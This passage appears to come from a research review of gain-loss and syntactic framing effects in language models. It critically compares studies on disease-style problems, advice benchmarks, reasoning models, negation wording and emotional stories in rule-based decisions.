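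| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

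Without cards, all six models leaned in the same direction as people, with gaps of 27 to 79 points. Each model's gap was at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored problems, so the topics can't explain the lean. The no-card gap also varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, across the original wording and two paraphrases with the same numbers and frame.

### What the cards changed

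The gap was smaller with cards than without them in 17 of 18 cases. Chandramouli and Gernand had set a limit of 10 points from zero before most of the runs, and the whole 95% confidence interval fell within that limit in only two of those cases.

The gap may have shrunk because most cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, rather than because the models relied less on the wording. These cards described the gamble as slower or less certain in its timing, with worse side effects and more people or property exposed if it failed. The models most often opened the worst-case and reliability cards, which both emphasise the gamble's uncertainty. With gain wording, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so a general push towards that option would mostly increase safe choices under loss wording and narrow the gap.

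For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap between gain and loss wording fell from 27 points without cards to 7 with four cards. But in a regression over all versions of the problems, loss wording lowered the log-odds of a safe choice by about 2.1 in both conditions. The cards seem to have changed the baseline rate of safe choices while leaving the effect of the wording about the same, although such estimates are imprecise when one rate is close to 100%.

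Two other features of the design make the change hard to interpret. The benefits card described what each option kept, and the worst-case card described what it lost, so a model that opened both saw the outcomes in both wordings. The prompt also changed from a single question without cards to two steps with cards.

The prompt format stayed the same between two cards and four. Over that range, the gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Under loss wording, those two models chose the safe option less often when they could open more cards, even though the cards favoured that option.

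### The comparison with students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original problems to 198 Penn State students, who could open up to four cards. When students opened no card or one, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones, a difference of 19 points. When they opened more, their choices did not clearly differ between the two wordings.

This is weak evidence about how wording affects people, and even weaker evidence about the effect of opening cards. Every student saw the two gain-worded problems first, and no topic appeared in both wordings, so topic, order or fatigue could have caused the difference. The students also chose how many cards to open. They opened at most one in 28% of gain-worded decisions and 54% of loss-worded ones, so the groups differ in more than the amount of information.

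Pooling all 792 decisions removes the problem of self-selection. Across them, the students chose the safe option 67% of the time with gain wording and 56% with loss wording. That 11-point gap is close to Kühberger's average, but topic and order still affect it.

### Conversational and reasoning models

All six models answered without reasoning. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared conversational models with reasoning models. They gave three pairs of gambles to 360 people and 20 models, some of which were intermediate training stages of one model family. Each pair appeared once with money to win and once with the same amounts to lose. One pair was a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500.

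The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always takes the higher expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices depended more on the order of the options and on whether the prompt asked for an explanation than the reasoning models' choices did. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model's choices and human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparisons within pairs of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning separates the two groups.

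Ge and colleagues conclude that conversational models are highly sensitive to gain-loss framing and reasoning models are not. However, they did not reword one outcome, since losing 3,500 is not another description of winning 3,500. They scored consistency by whether a preference reverses when gains become losses:

consistency = 1 − average of |*g* − (1 − *l*)|

Here *g* is the share choosing a given option when the outcomes are gains, and *l* is the share choosing it when they are losses. Someone who maximises expected payoff scores 1, because the option with the larger average win also has the larger average loss, so they choose it for gains and reject it for losses. But people who behave as prospect theory predicts also score highly. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment with a similar pair, 20% took the gamble for gains, while 92% took it and 8% declined it for losses, which gives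 1 − |0.20 − 0.08| = 0.88.

People scored as less sensitive to framing than conversational models, but on this measure a strong human reaction to gains and losses counts as consistency. A model that always picks the first option scores 0 when the order stays the same, because its choice never reverses. Some of the conversational models' apparent sensitivity to framing may therefore be position bias.

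The results also don't show how a reasoning model would answer the disease problem. In all three pairs the expected payoffs differed, so a model could calculate which option was better. In the disease problem, both programmes have 200 expected survivors, so a model that does the calculation still has to choose between them, and the wording could determine its choice.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs from the same gambles. All the leading models then moved away from the choices with the highest expected payoff, and the conversational models moved furthest. These lists are less exact equivalents than rewordings, because a short random list only approximates the probabilities behind it.

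### More reasoning, or a familiar puzzle?

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the October 2026 test of reasoning limits described earlier, included five framing problems set in business management. The average framing score was −0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score means a framing effect in the same direction as in humans. The score was negative in all seven models, and more reasoning did not reliably bring it closer to zero.

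With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned for an average of 620 and GPT-5.1 for 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more than 1,000 but often exceeded their lowest limit. The test therefore covers only a modest range of reasoning lengths, though it does compare some reasoning with none.

The direction is harder to explain, because all six models in the Penn State study followed the human pattern. The paper suggests that training may have pushed models past neutrality. But the sign of each score depends on benchmark settings that record which way people lean and whether the answer scale is reversed. A mistake in those settings would reverse the result for every model. Because the result comes from only five problems, the settings are worth checking before anyone relies on the paper's explanation.

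A model might also give consistent answers because it has seen the puzzle before. Ge and colleagues changed the amounts in their gambles to reduce this risk, but a model could easily recognise one of their pairs, which is a 1979 pair from Kahneman and Tversky with both amounts divided by 25.

Recognizing the problem does not necessarily make a model more consistent. Texts about the disease problem explain that the versions are equivalent, but they also report what people usually choose, so a model could learn to repeat the human pattern. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may have done this in the Penn State study. When they had cards, nearly all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak with "400 people will die for certain". In that version, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% for every other version. Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the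 explicit mention of deaths could also be responsible.

Memory of the disease story can't explain the whole effect found without cards. In the original problems, loss wording appeared only with the storm and the wildfire, and every model still had a gap of at least 23 points. But the numbers 600, 400 and 200 were the same as in the famous version, so a model could have recognised those instead. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use unfamiliar numbers, keep the expected outcomes equal, and run the same model with reasoning on and off.

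### Advice that depends on the stated probability

Requests for advice look less like textbook puzzles. FrameBench-HPS, the benchmark used in the advice experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, contains 240 invented decisions, such as whether to start a treatment. Each appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, or with the equivalent chance of failure. In the main test, seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

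The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Only 42 of these changes were between "yes" and "no", while the rest involved "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" with gain wording to "no" with loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". A clinic asking about a new treatment would therefore rarely get opposite advice, but the loss wording would often make the advice more cautious.

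GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of comparisons. The other six models changed theirs in 21.6% to 33.4%. Those six include Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that had seemed insensitive to framing with gambles, and a Qwen3 model that wrote out its reasoning. The scenarios don't specify how good success would be or how bad failure would be, so reasoning can't settle these decisions by calculating an expected payoff, much as it couldn't settle the choice between two equally good portfolios.

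The models also rated the action as riskier with loss wording, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Perhaps the size of the stated percentage affects their ratings, since the loss wording gives the chance of failure, which is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on three models. In the first, they told the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them. In the second, which they call probability canonicalization, they put both probabilities into the prompt in a standard form.

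| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Direct change between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.5% |
| Instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.8% | 1.6% |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | 0.4% |

The second remedy reduced disagreement to about the level of identical prompts, 7.1%. It works largely by removing the difference between the prompts, so the drop is less surprising than it looks, and it doesn't show that the steadier advice is better. A clinic could apply this remedy without access to the model by having its software add the complement to every stated probability. The instruction left most of the effect in place, as did telling shopping agents to ignore position.

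Zhang and colleagues cite *DeFrame*, by Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), as another attempt to make models less sensitive to changes in framing that preserve meaning. Its debiasing method takes the framing into account.

### A vote with two descriptions

The two versions of the voting problem mentioned at the start of the report are also equivalent, but less obviously so. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, everyone must choose A or B. Those who choose A always survive, and those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose B. The first version opens by stating that anyone who chooses A will survive. The second leaves readers to infer this, but states that everyone will survive if most people choose B.

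With the second version, B answers rose from 3 to 39 of 40 for Claude models, from 5 to 45 of 45 for Llama models, and from 2 of 99 to 67 of 100 for GPT models. Grok models changed least, from 14 to 21 of 40, a difference that chance could explain. For all the model families combined, B answers rose from 9% to 73%, somewhat above the overall rates given earlier. The paper's counts of models are also inconsistent, so its totals are approximate.

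Some of this change may be reasonable, because the best choice depends on what others will do. A model may assume that the other voters read the same text, and a text that emphasises everyone's survival plausibly leads more of them to choose B, which makes B safer. The change could also occur because each version states a fact that the other leaves out, and the model fails to infer the missing one. Stating both facts in both versions would test this, and would be equivalent to giving both probabilities.

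### Should and should not

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested a different kind of rewording on 23 models. They wrote 14 ethical dilemmas, such as whether someone should steal to pay for medical care, and worded a proposed decision for each in four ways. They asked the models 30 times whether they agreed or disagreed with each wording.

For each form, Elkins and Chun converted the answers into a rate of support for the action. Disagreeing that someone "should not" steal, for example, counts as support for stealing. Their index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest, so 0 means the form makes no difference and 1 is the largest possible difference. The index averaged 0.52 across all models, with 0.36 for both American and Chinese commercial models and 0.81 for small open-source ones.

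They say small models endorse an action up to 97% of the time when the proposed decision contains "not", and suggest that the models overlook the negation. Converting their averages back into the share of answers that agreed suggests another explanation.

| Proposed decision | Chinese commercial | American commercial | Small open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| Should not do it | 73% | 60% | 20% |
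| Pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| Don't pursue the goal if it means doing it | 51% | 39% | 3% |

The small models disagreed with most proposals in every form. A model that answered "disagree" to every proposal, regardless of its content, would get the maximum score of 1. Overlooking "not" could explain the second row, where the small models agreed about as rarely as in the first. Overlooking it doesn't explain the last row well, because a model that ignored the negation should have agreed about as often as in the third row. A general tendency to disagree fits both the second and last rows, and resembles the leaning towards "no" that other researchers have found.

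The forms aren't strictly equivalent either. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required can consistently reject both "they should do it" and "they should not do it". Adding "may do it" as a third answer would distinguish that view from a contradiction.

Elkins and Chun attribute the commercial models' advantage to investment in alignment, the training that shapes a model's values and conduct, rather than to size. The two are hard to separate in their data because the open-source group contained only small models. The index also varied widely within the commercial groups: it was 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.20 for GPT-5.1 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reasoning lowered it from 0.48 to 0.23 in Grok 4.1, but had less effect in the other model family tested with and without reasoning, and worsened results on some dilemmas.

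### Emotional stories under fixed rules

The same two researchers found almost the opposite when decisions followed explicit rules. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had six models decide on grade appeals, loan applications and emergency triage. Loan decisions, for example, depended on thresholds for credit score and debt. Some prompts added an emotional story, such as an account of family illness, and others added a neutral text of nearly the same length.

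Across 12,113 comparisons, the emotional story changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +2.1). More intense stories did not have a larger effect. The models responded correctly to 84.4% of changes in the relevant evidence, so they were not simply repeating one answer. They resisted the story even without an instruction to ignore it.

Chun and Elkins estimate that the models are 110 to 300 times as resistant as people, but this ratio has little meaning. The human figures are a range from earlier studies of different tasks, and nobody gave these cases to people. The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors because it divides by an estimate close to zero. If about half the cases end in approval, the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to an effect of roughly 0.05 on their scale, compared with 0.3 for the weakest human effect, which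 would make the ratio about six. An average close to zero could also hide changes in individual decisions that cancel out.

Even so, the contrast with advice is large, and the rules probably explain much of it. A credit score is above or below the threshold whatever the applicant's story, whereas the advice scenarios leave the model to decide how much risk is acceptable. An emotional story also differs from gain-loss wording because it adds irrelevant facts to a case instead of changing how the prompt states the relevant ones. A model that ignores such stories could therefore still be swayed by gain-loss wording. A lender could test for this by describing the same applicant as having repaid 90% of past loans or defaulted on 10%, with a rule that sets the minimum repayment rate.
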